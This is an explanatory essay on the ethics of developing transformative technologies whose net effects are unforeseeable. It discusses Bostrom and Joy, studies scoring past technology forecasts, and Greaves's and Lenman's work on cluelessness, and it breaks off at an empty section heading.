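# Developing transformative technology when its net effects cannot be forecast

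## The question and the three arguments it has to decide between

A transformative technology changes living conditions, institutions and later invention on the scale of agriculture, printing or nuclear physics. People deciding whether to develop one can usually foresee some of its effects, but rarely the sum of them over generations, so they rarely know whether it will leave the world better off. For about half a century, philosophers, lawyers and engineers have disagreed over what a responsible person should do in this position. Some would go ahead because of the benefits they foresee, others would hold back because of the effects nobody can foresee, and many think the choice makes no difference because someone will develop the technology anyway.

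Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described the problem in *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), a short piece on the ethics of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). He imagines someone with a part in a coming technological revolution, such as an inventor, research funder, regulator or voter. This person wants to act with integrity and needs to know what morality requires and what it merely permits. Bostrom complains that applied ethics offers them little help, because it has a large literature on war, abortion and the duties of doctors but very little on events that can alter billions of lives for centuries.

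A year later, Bostrom (2007), in *Technological revolutions*, named several sources of the difficulty: the long-term impacts are unpredictable, the role of human agency in bringing about a revolution is problematic, and a revolution can reshape culture, perhaps even human nature, as well as the material conditions of life.

### Near effects and later effects

The 2006 piece opens with four cases in which a technology's near effects differed from its later ones. About eleven thousand years ago, people in and around Mesopotamia took up farming. Their numbers grew rapidly, but their nutrition and quality of life fell, at least at first. Denser populations sped up cultural and technical development only later, so a forager who judged farming by its results over a few generations would have had good reason to reject it. The early results of printing looked better. Johannes Gutenberg's movable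 type, which Bostrom dates to 1448, was used to print Bibles in quantity and later contributed to the Reformation, the scientific revolution and mass literacy. An improved version of the same process was later used to print *Mein Kampf*.

Atomic physics and quantum mechanics laid the foundation, in the first three decades of the twentieth century, for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build a nuclear bomb before Hitler could. ARPANET went the other way, from defence to civilian use. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States responded by setting up a military research agency, whose computer network grew into the Internet. Bostrom writes that the agency wanted communications that could survive a nuclear attack. Charles Herzfeld, who directed the agency in the mid-1960s, later denied this and said the aim was to share a small number of powerful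 research computers. The Internet turned out very different from either aim.

These cases have no common direction, so nobody can correct a near-term forecast with a rule such as "early gains become losses". They are also famous because their later effects were enormous, so they show that later effects can differ from near-term ones, but not how often this happens.

Bostrom suggests asking how today's moral principles and impact assessments would have fared if somebody had applied them on the eve of an earlier technological revolution. He expects the exercise to make assessors more modest. It might also alert them to effects they tend to overlook, such as changes in the balance of power, in what people want, in the size of the population and, perhaps most of all, in which further inventions become possible. In 2006, he thought it was too early to tell whether formal studies of a technology's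 ethical, social and legal implications would improve policy.

The debate is older than these essays. Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), argued that an ethics built for near and visible consequences was no longer adequate for modern technology, and that where humanity's survival is at stake a bad forecast should weigh more than a good one. David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), described a "dilemma of control" in which a technology's harms are hard to know while it is still easy to change, and by the time people know them, changing it is hard. In 1992 governments adopted the Rio Declaration, which contains the best-known international wording of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved the harm. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment",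 the deliberate abandonment of some lines of research, in *Why the future doesn't need us* (*Wired*, April 2000), which expanded his October 1999 talk *Technology and humanity reach crossroads*. Within weeks, a reply titled *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) dismissed the idea as unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring earlier work on the subject.

Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and above all about self-replication. An organism or machine that copies itself can spread from a single accident, whereas a bomb explodes only once. These technologies also would not need rare materials or large plants, so individuals with the right knowledge could do damage that had once taken a state. He granted the benefits, including cures for most diseases and longer lives. He expected the danger to build up through many small advances, each sensible on its own, rather than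 from one reckless decision. But his warning also rested on forecasts, and forecasts of harm can fail in the same way as forecasts of benefit. In 2000 he thought a breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that would build almost any product by placing its molecules, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one.

### What people can know about a technology in advance

A predictable outcome, in the sense used here, is an effect, good or bad, that people can foresee with reasonable confidence before the technology is in wide use. There are such effects. peterhartree (2021), in *Nick Bostrom*, an introduction to the philosopher's work, quotes him on the "vast gulf" between knowing exactly what will happen and having no clue. The net effect is a different quantity: the value of everything that happens if people develop the technology, minus the value of what would have happened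 otherwise. Write N for the net effect, F for the part that people can foresee and U for the rest:

N = F + U

The split is a simplification, because near effects lead to later ones. But it shows where people who agree about the available facts can still disagree about N.

A technology's net effect depends on what would happen without it, and that can change while the technology stays the same. For a physicist who joined the Manhattan Project fearing a German bomb, the alternative to an American weapon was a German one. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that alternative without changing the physics of the bomb. Joy recounts that some of the physicists then felt that perhaps the work should stop. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project, argued for continuing so that the new United Nations would have foreknowledge of atomic weapons.

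A technology can also change the standard by which people judge it. An entry on technological revolutions at LessWrong, a web forum, contrasts past revolutions, which changed how people dealt with the natural world, with coming ones that may change people's own memory, mood and mortality. When Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about the prospect of humans merging with robots, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He may well have been right, but people also get used to bad conditions. If people are content after a technology has changed them, that is weak evidence that the change was good.

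U covers several ways of not knowing. Under risk, a person can list the outcomes and has good grounds for giving each a probability. Before Trinity, the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy reports that a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and that Edward Teller, whose earlier calculation had raised the alarm, says he was later able to dismiss the danger entirely. The feared outcome was definite, and physicists could use established physics to estimate its probability, but the estimate still depended on the calculation being right. peterhartree mentions a later thermonuclear test in which an error in the model led physicists to expect a far smaller explosion than the one that occurred, which poisoned civilians downwind.

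Deep uncertainty is the condition in which the evidence does not support any one set of probabilities for the outcomes. Human extinction is an example. Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30 percent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Both estimates allow a risk of 40 percent, but there are no comparable cases to show whether the risk is 40 percent or 4 percent. peterhartree finds that people who put numbers on the total risk for this century rarely go below 10 percent, and recommends treating these numbers with great skepticism.

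Ignorance goes further, because the outcome is missing from the list of possibilities. Joy's example is DDT, an insecticide that health authorities used to try to eliminate malarial mosquitoes, which became resistant to it. A planner who had never thought of resistance could not have assigned it a probability, and better estimates of the outcomes already listed would not have helped. Joy attributes such surprises to feedback among the many parts of a complex system, especially when human behaviour is one of them. However, ignorance depends on who is planning and when. Joy also lists antibiotic resistance, but Alexander Fleming had warned as early as 1945 that underdosing with penicillin would breed resistant bacteria.

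### What going ahead can mean

"Proceed" can mean doing the research, building a working version, using it within limits, or releasing it widely. The history of nuclear weapons includes all four. Physicists studied the atom for decades, and then the Manhattan Project built a weapon and detonated it once in a desert, in the Trinity test. Some scientists proposed a further limited use, demonstrating the bomb instead of attacking a city. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki instead. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both powers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. A person could consistently have favoured any one of these steps and opposed the next.

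The steps also differ in how well people can guard against mistakes. Before Trinity, Oppenheimer arranged for a possible evacuation of southwestern New Mexico, a precaution that makes sense for a test but not for an arms race. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds more generally that societies tend to manage risks more effectively, and with less dispute, when the risks come from research rather than from technology deployed afterwards. The same is true when the mechanism of harm is well understood, even if the technology is new.

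There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the separation between research and release. First, Joy argued that a laboratory accident with a self-replicating technology could have the same effect as a wide release, so the research stage may already carry the whole danger. Second, taking one step creates pressure to take the next. Joy doubted that Oppenheimer's stated reason explained why work on the atomic bomb continued after Germany's defeat, and thought it more likely that the project had built up momentum, with the test so close.

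### The three arguments

The argument from known benefits runs as follows.

1. The technology will, with reasonable confidence, bring large benefits.
2. Its foreseeable harms are smaller than those benefits.
3. Its unforeseeable effects give no reason to expect a worse total, so a decision can leave them out.
4. People may develop a technology when the effects that count in the decision are good on balance.
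5. Therefore they may develop this one.

Often nobody disputes the opening premises. Joy himself thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. The argument depends on premise 3, which in effect sets U to zero. The obvious evidence for that premise is the historical record. Bostrom, in a passage that peterhartree quotes, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and calls the cumulative effect so far overwhelmingly positive. But he adds that luck, not care, has kept humanity from drawing a ball that destroys the civilization that invents it. If he is right, the good record so far is poor evidence about the effects of the next invention.

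The argument from unknown harm starts from the part that the argument from known benefits leaves out.

1. The technology may cause harm that nobody can now foresee or rule out.
2. Some of that harm could be irreversible, up to an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects).
3. The possibility of irreversible harm outweighs known benefits, even when nobody can say how probable the harm is.
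4. Therefore people should not develop the technology.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3. The first two premises are hard to deny of any transformative technology, which is a weakness as well as a strength, because premise 3 would then have ruled out farming and printing too. It may even rule out stopping. peterhartree says a general halt to technological progress seems unacceptable because it would presumably leave much of the world exposed to famine, drought and easily preventable disease. The resulting deaths would be as irreversible as any other loss. A defender therefore needs either a way to tell which possibilities deserve weight or a reason to count the harms of acting more heavily than the harms of refraining. Joy's case is stronger than this bare version because he named a mechanism, runaway replication, and did not rely only on the possibility that something might go wrong.

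The argument from inevitability concerns the "otherwise" in the definition of the net effect.

1. Somebody will develop the technology whatever any one person, company or government chooses.
2. If so, no one's choice changes the net effect.
3. A choice that does not change the net effect needs no justification.
4. Therefore the question whether to proceed is empty.

On this view, N is zero for each person who decides, because the technology would exist even if they abstained. The argument depends on premise 2, which somebody can reject while accepting a very strong form of premise 1. One such form is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that humanity will obtain all important basic capabilities unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Yet Bostrom advises differential technology development, which means bringing risk-reducing technologies forward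 and delaying risk-increasing ones. That advice makes sense only if the order and timing of inventions matter even when their eventual arrival is certain. The physicists who raced Germany to the bomb also assumed that it mattered who built it first.

The conclusion is also weaker than many who use the argument seem to think. If the choice really is empty, abstaining is as permissible as building, and a company that builds still needs some other reason to build.

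## Which effects of a technology have been predictable

The argument from known benefits starts from the claim that somebody can foresee those benefits with reasonable confidence. Old forecasts offer a check on that claim, because people can now compare them with what happened. But forecasts differ in what they are about, and it helps to separate five layers:

- technical capability: whether anybody can build something that does the job
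- date: when they first manage it
- adoption: how many people use it, and for what
- particular social effects: a change in crime, wages or where people live, for example
- net value: whether the world is better off than it would have been without the technology

A forecaster can correctly predict what a technology will be able to do but be wrong about its social effects. John J. Carty, an engineer who worked for AT&T, wrote in 1891 that telephony without wires was an interesting possibility. According to a history of the telephone from Elon University, he also expected a world telephone system to join all the people of the earth "into one brotherhood". Engineers have since built wireless telephones and a world telephone system, but these have not united people as he expected.

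Forecasts of a social effect usually depend on capability and adoption as well, since a machine that nobody builds or uses changes little. Roughly,

P(effect) = P(built) × P(used, if built) × P(effect, if used)

Someone who is 70 percent sure of each of three steps should be only about 34 percent sure of the effect. This calculation does not apply to net value, because net value is a sum over all effects, not an event that either happens or does not.

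Professional forecasters mostly predict what a technology will be able to do, when it will arrive and how quickly people will adopt it. The definition of technology forecasting in the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) covers the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of a useful machine or process, but not its effects on people's lives.

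### How researchers scored old forecasts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared 1,556 predictions by Americans with the outcomes. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed a famous list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, had called "very likely" by 2000. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected predictions about ground warfare from a novel, a magazine article, a book and two sets of defence studies.

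Two further sets come from overlapping teams. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) covers only technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extends the method to the economy, population, energy and the environment, using 16 documents that the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, chose.

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as a hit | Result |
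|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | 1,556, from 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to it | Under half |
| Albright | 100, from 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of "good" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, from the 1990s for 2020 | Ready for use by 2020, with partial credit | Average score 0.76 |
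| Mullins | 435, at least 10 years ahead | Happened close to the predicted year | 35% |

The results differ so much partly because Kott and Perconti scored whether a capability existed by a deadline, while Mullins usually required the forecaster to get the date right too. Kott and Perconti gave full credit if, by 2020, a tested system existed anywhere in the developed world, a company was selling it, or somebody was using it even experimentally. A system that arrived in 2005 counted as much as one that arrived in 2019. Mullins accepted an event only if it fell within 30 percent of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made twenty years ahead, that allows six years each way, so an invention that came ten years early was a miss.

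Everyone who scored these forecasts had trouble with vague wording. Albright left it to the judges, who disagreed most about entries such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. Kott and Perconti discarded statements like "growing role of information" and removed the qualifications from others, so a forecast that a weapon was possible if research went well was scored as a forecast that it would exist. Mullins used a dictionary in which "several" meant four to ten, "soon" meant one to five years, and "likely" meant that the event would happen. Forecasts with "may" or "could" were excluded. Such rules make the scoring repeatable, but they also mean that nobody tested the cautious forecasts as their authors meant them.

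### Capability and date

Kahn and Wiener's most accurate forecasts were about machines that process or carry information. About 80 percent of their forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. The judges rated forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes highly, and gave low marks to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average score of 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why.

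Albright's explanation is that computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. That is plausible, but other fields had trends too. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), a look back at the Hudson Institute's work, points out that anyone who extrapolated the pace of progress in transport, materials and medicines from 1966 would have expected far more than arrived. Only electronics advanced faster than its past suggested. A forecaster in 1967 could not be sure which trends would continue.

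Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, rejects the charitable reading that they meant something weaker, because the book also lists "less likely" innovations on which they would have accepted odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83 percent. Their "very likely" innovations should have had a better chance than that. Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so it is hard to know how good a score 45 percent was.

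It is harder to predict when a capability will arrive than whether it will. In the sample Mullins used for statistical tests, at least 236 of 423 predicted events (56 percent) happened at some point, but only 152 happened close enough to the predicted date to count as hits. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and that quantitative methods are best at predicting when. In the later study by Mullins, however, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts came true at any time, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts that extended a numerical trend. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one unusual report, published by the RAND Corporation in 1964, which predicted for 1984 a light rocket weapon much like the bazooka that soldiers had carried since 1942.

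Mullins found no loss of accuracy at longer horizons: 34 percent of ten-year forecasts were hits, and 36 percent of those looking more than twenty years ahead. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the accepted window grows with the horizon. For a forecast made t years ahead the window is 1 + 0.6t years wide. Mullins assumed that an uninformed guesser faces an event equally likely to fall in any of 59 years, so the chance of a lucky hit is

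(1 + 0.6t) / 59

That gives 12 percent at ten years and 32 percent at thirty. By this standard, the ten-year forecasts did much better than chance, and the longest-range forecasts did barely better. This fits the sharp drop after ten years that Fye and colleagues found.

The report by Mullins also claims that every forecasting method beats a guess, but its test does not support this. The test's starting assumption was that each method was at least as good as guessing, and a lack of strong evidence against that assumption does not show that a method is better. Expert forecasts scored 17 percent, below the average of 21 percent for a guess.

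Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, have no comparable record. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking anyone's accuracy. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before. At least one of those medians must be wrong by more than six years. Forecasters can check predictions of test scores sooner, but these predictions are about what AI will be able to do and when, not how it will affect society.

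### Adoption

Engineers demonstrated facsimile transmission before Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, but offices did not widely adopt fax machines until the 1980s. A forecaster who knew that the machine worked would still have known little about when people would buy it. Mullins makes the same point with flying cars. Somebody had built one by 2010, so a forecast that they would exist by then was correct, but a forecast that they would be common was wrong.

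Adoption depends on what people already have. William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, said in 1878 that Americans needed the telephone more than the British, who had plenty of messengers and errand boys. This was reasonable for Britain at the time, but it proved wrong because wages, habits and the telephone network all changed. Sometimes a technology is feasible but people do not want it. In 1998 *The future is not what it used to be* gave the example of automated grocery and department stores.

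Short-range forecasts have been somewhat more accurate. Kott and Perconti report results from TechCast, a project that forecast when technologies would reach 30 percent adoption in industrialized countries. For forecasts ten years ahead, the average error ranged from one year in one direction to three years in the other. The project apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30 percent, which is weaker evidence than a count of sales. Kott and Perconti left adoption out of their own study because armies often buy new equipment only when a war requires it.

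In the AI survey, the same researchers who gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation also requires firms to adopt the machines. But 69 years is a long time for firms to leave machines that outperform people unused, and the framing of a question can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Some of the gap may therefore come from how people answer survey questions rather than from their considered views on adoption.

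### Particular social effects

Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Technical expertise helped weakly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not help. This is the most direct evidence comparing the two kinds of prediction, but it covers one country and a period that ended in 1940.

The historian Jill Lepore came to a similar view about a book of predictions for 2018 that an American foreign-policy group published in 1968. *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (The Frailest Thing, 2018) quotes her finding that most of the expected machines had arrived and that most had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968". Her finding is a reader's judgement of the book rather than a count.

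In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared early predictions about the telephone with its later history. People expected it to strengthen democracy, take business from the post office, let people move out of cities, reduce loneliness and spoil the art of writing. They disagreed about whether it would help the police or criminals. Pool had earlier noted that the predictions that the telephone would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from the police or the people developing the telephone system.

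We would learn little about the balance of a technology's effects by counting how many forecasts of particular effects were correct. Forecasts that the telephone would help the police were correct, as were forecasts that it would help criminals, but neither established whether it would raise or lower the amount of crime.

UCLA Anderson Review, a business school's research magazine, describes two tournaments in which social and behavioural scientists forecast social change month by month for a year. Their forecasts were on average no more accurate than the general public's, and often worse than those of simple statistical models. The tournaments overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic, which made forecasting harder. But a transformative technology is also a large disturbance, and its effects last much longer than a year.

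H. G. Wells is the best counterexample. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that Paul Crabtree, a retired government analyst, found about 80 percent of the predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) to be at least partly right. Many of them were social, such as the spread of cities and the growth of a poor, uneducated underclass. "Partly right" is a loose standard, though. Wells expected greater New York to hold 40 million people, about twice the number it reached, and he put the future of the aeroplane in a footnote. People also still read his forecasts partly because they turned out well, and a reader in 1901 could not have known to trust him over the other forecasters of that year.

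### Effects that people have already observed

A technology's net effect can remain in dispute even after its individual effects are known. The telephone let people discuss private matters without writing them down, and it replaced some unannounced visits from relatives and salesmen. It also brought shared lines on which neighbours could listen, wiretaps and unwanted sales calls. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the telephone left its users with more privacy or less, because they have to decide how much an overheard conversation matters compared with an avoided visit.

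In other cases people disagree about the cause. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used American payroll records to follow workers in jobs that generative AI can partly do, such as programming and customer service. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in these jobs had fallen since late 2022, while employment among older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. The researchers took this as an early sign of AI's effect on employment.

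Sceptics pointed out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. Either change could hurt young programmers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues partly addressed this by comparing workers inside the same firm at the same time, which removes the effect of any shock that hits everyone in the firm equally. But some shocks may hit junior programmers in particular, since a firm that has overhired may well start cutting back by hiring fewer beginners. Economists were still arguing about the cause in 2026.

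This dispute is about one effect, in one country, over a few years, with unusually good data. To settle it, economists would need to know how many young people would have had these jobs without AI. Estimating a technology's net value requires the same kind of comparison for every effect, including effects that have not happened yet, and then a common measure for jobs, health, power and everything else. None of the retrospective studies attempts this. Forecasts of what a technology will do to society have the form "because of X, Y will happen", and Mullins excluded even single statements of this form on the ground that nobody can verify them.

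### How far the record can be trusted

These studies cover only forecasts that somebody could score, which probably makes forecasting look better than it is. Mullins extracted 761 usable forecasts and could verify only 57 percent of them. Kott and Perconti graded forecasts for 2020 in a 2018 paper, and their judges all worked for the US Army. Their paper also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where a wrong forecast could matter most.

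Their most serious omission, as they acknowledge, is technologies that arrived without anyone in the sample predicting them. A forecaster who correctly names five inventions but misses the most important one gets a perfect score. For someone deciding whether to develop a transformative technology, the invention the forecaster missed may determine the outcome.

Popular stories about forecasting have the opposite bias, because people enjoy hearing about foolish predictions. Many histories of the telephone quote a fabricated memo, dated 1876, in which the telegraph company Western Union dismisses Bell's invention as hardly more than a toy. Wondermark's *True Stuff* searched for the memo and found no trace of it in newspapers before 1900, and no document up to 1950 that contained its exact wording. Such stories are poor evidence that experts always underestimate new technology. Fye and colleagues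 found that forecasts were about as likely to put an event too late as too early.

Few of the scored forecasts concern anything on the scale of printing or farming. Typical examples are a laser-guided tank shell and a satellite broadcast, which fit into an existing society without changing much of it. Their effects should therefore be easier to foresee than those of a transformative technology.

With those limits, the record supports fairly high confidence in forecasts of capability where a steady trend is already under way, especially in computing and communications, but less confidence in forecasts of when a capability will arrive. Forecasts of adoption deserve some trust about ten years ahead. The safest forecasts of social effects stay close to what the device does, such as the forecast that doctors and fire brigades would find the telephone useful. The argument for going ahead starts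 from known benefits, which are often of this kind, so that premise can be sound. There is no record of success or failure for forecasts of net value, and a good record of forecasting capability cannot substitute for one.

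## Whether known benefits can decide the matter when the rest is unknown

Suppose a technology will cure a common disease and its foreseeable harms are small, as its backers claim. The argument from known benefits still depends on its third premise, that a decision can leave out U, the part of the net effect that nobody can foresee. People usually defend this premise by saying that the unforeseen good and bad effects cancel out.

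### The cancellation argument

This could mean that the effects will in fact balance, leaving U close to zero. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argues that this is very unlikely. Her example is a person who stops to help an old lady across the road. The pause delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and, before long, which child some couple conceives. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of the pause. The number of lives affected grows with each generation, whereas the philosopher J. J. C. Smart had compared remote effects to ripples that fade on a pond.

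The unknown effects do not cancel out by chance either. Suppose that each one adds or removes one unit of value with equal probability, independently of the others. Greaves points out that the sum's expected distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. With 10,000 effects, most cancel out, but the expected remainder is about 80 units, eight times as large as a known benefit of 10 units.

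A better version of the argument uses expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If we have no reason to think that building the technology would make a distant war more or less likely, the war counts equally on both sides and drops out of the comparison. If the same is true of every unforeseen effect, the unforeseen effects have a net expected value of zero and the known benefits decide the matter.

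For example, let the foreseeable part F have a mean of 10 units and a standard deviation of 2, and let U have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. If both follow normal distributions and are independent, then

E(N) = 10 + 0 = 10

SD(N) = √(2² + 100²) ≈ 100

P(N > 0) ≈ 54%

The expected net effect is the full 10 units, but the chance that the technology does more good than harm is only slightly above 50 percent. The chance that it does more than 100 units of net harm is about 14 percent. Better forecasts of the benefits would hardly help, because even if F were exactly 10, the chance of a good result would still be 54 percent.

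Someone who could take a hundred independent bets of this kind would come out ahead about 84 percent of the time, which is a good reason to follow expected value in insurance or medicine. This reason is weaker for transformative technologies, because there are few of them and one could make any further bets impossible.

The example also assumes that the mean of U is exactly zero. Suppose instead that the evidence is consistent with any mean from −20 to +20. The expected net effect could then be anywhere from −10 to +30. The standard deviation of 100 made the outcome hard to predict but did not change the expected value, whereas this much smaller uncertainty about the mean leaves us unable to tell whether the expected value is positive. If the known benefit were 25 units, the range would be +5 to +45, and the expected net effect would be positive throughout. Known benefits can therefore decide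 the matter if they are larger than the reasonable uncertainty about the mean of U.

### Lenman's objection

The philosopher James Lenman questioned whether anyone may assume that unknown effects have a mean of zero. His 2000 paper argued against consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* summarizes his argument that acts normally have massive and inscrutable effects if they affect who will be born. Many of the most important acts influence who will be born directly, and a great many trivial ones do so indirectly. The foreseeable consequences are therefore "a drop in the ocean" and give little reason to think one act better than another.

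Greaves replies that people can still use expected value to decide, because the effects they cannot foresee are equally likely whichever option they choose. Lenman rejects this reply because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose you know only that a book's cover has a single colour. The probability that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten named colours, including red.

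Greaves accepts that the unlimited principle is false but thinks some restricted version must be true. Statisticians who analyse medical trials often begin with a "flat" prior, a form of indifference, and few people reject their doctor's advice for that reason. Her road-crossing case also has a symmetry that the book case lacks, because for any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does.

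The forum post *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, which shares its title with Lenman's paper, agrees that invisible stakes do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. It adds that consequences would still matter even if people could not track them. Greaves notes that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so people who reject consequentialism cannot ignore the problem either. A developer who cites a technology's benefits has already appealed to consequences.

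### Why technology is usually the harder case

Greaves calls cases like the road crossing "simple" cluelessness. She contrasts them with "complex" cluelessness, which has three conditions:

- there are reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one option tend to be substantially better
- there are also reasons to think this of the other option
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other

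Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and foreign money for health care may weaken the pressure on a government to provide it. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether such effects are good or bad, and the two sides are not symmetrical. No sensible principle requires assigning a probability of one half to a claim merely because the arguments about it are inconclusive.

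Greaves also lists large government decisions, such as whether to go to war. A transformative technology usually belongs in that group. Research on dangerous viruses may lead to vaccines, but it may also teach somebody how to make a weapon. Without the research, the vaccines would be less likely and the same knowledge would not spread. Both effects therefore depend on the choice, but estimating their size takes different evidence. The benefit of the vaccines depends on how often new diseases will appear, while the harm from the weapon depends on who will want one.

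The cancellation argument still holds for part of U. For example, building a laboratory delays traffic and changes which children are born, and these effects plausibly cancel out in expectation. The argument fails for effects that we have a specific reason to expect but cannot weigh. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a short discussion note, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes. If that is correct, the cancellation argument is even weaker.

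Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues against Lenman that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people can follow them without tracing each act to its end. Invention may be one such pattern. Inventions seem to have improved life on the whole, which is evidence that the mean of U is positive. But Bostrom's warning about luck applies to this evidence, and transformative technologies have too little in common for one to be a good guide to the next.

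Another objection is that everyday decisions, such as choosing a degree or whether to have children, also meet the three conditions, yet most people make them without feeling paralysed. Greaves concludes that either the people who feel paralysed in the larger cases are overreacting, or the three conditions do not fully explain their discomfort. One difference is that a student bears most of the consequences of choosing the wrong degree, while a developer imposes the consequences on people who never agreed to them. This lack of consent is a good reason for more care, but it is a separate problem from cluelessness, so cluelessness alone may not be enough to condemn going ahead.

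### Imprecise probabilities

Someone who cannot defend any single value for the mean of U can decline to choose one. Imprecise probabilities represent a person's beliefs as the set of all probability functions that the evidence leaves open. In the worked example, the set has a function for every mean from −20 to +20. Building has a higher expected value than refraining on some of these functions and a lower one on others.

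Greaves compares three rules for choosing in this situation.

| Rule | When an option is permissible | Result in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | No other option is better on every function | Building and refraining are both permissible |
| Restrictive | No other option is better on any function | Neither is permissible |
| Supervaluational | Definitely, if it is best on every function; definitely not, if it is best on none | Indeterminate for both |

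The restrictive rule is hard to follow because a person must either build or refrain. The liberal rule allows both, but Greaves thinks it makes a hard decision look like the choice facing Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two equally good piles of hay. If two options are exactly equal, 2 extra units of benefit settle the choice. In the worked example, however, 2 extra units of known benefit shift the range from between −10 and +30 to between −8 and +32, so the net effect could still be positive or negative. Greaves finds the supervaluational rule the most promising account of why such choices are uncomfortable, although it doesn't settle what a developer should do.

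The liberal rule permits both developing the technology and abstaining, so neither the developer nor the person who abstains can show that the other is acting wrongly. It still forbids some choices, such as building without a safeguard that would improve the expected result on every function in the set.

Critics reply that a rational person should settle on one set of probabilities and maximize expected value. But any precise choice seems arbitrary, especially to someone who knows that there are outcomes nobody has thought of. Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that even a decision based on precise figures from experts is still a decision under uncertainty if the experts may be wrong.

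*Evaluating the Uncertainties* (Hansson, 2016) gives nuclear power as an example. An influential 1975 report predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor years. In about 15,000 reactor years of operation, there were ten accidents with core damage, or one per 1,500 reactor years. The comparison is rough, because the report studied American reactors and the count includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design. But engineers had much better evidence about reactors than anyone has about a technology that does not yet exist.

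A set of probabilities can also be too wide. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, notes that the normal rule for learning from evidence has problems when the starting set is as wide as possible. The worked example has a similar problem. If the mean of U could be anything, no known benefit could decide the matter, but if it lay between −5 and +5, a benefit of 10 would be enough. Anyone who claims to be clueless therefore has to defend the width of the range, just as their opponent has to defend a mean of zero.

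### Bracketing

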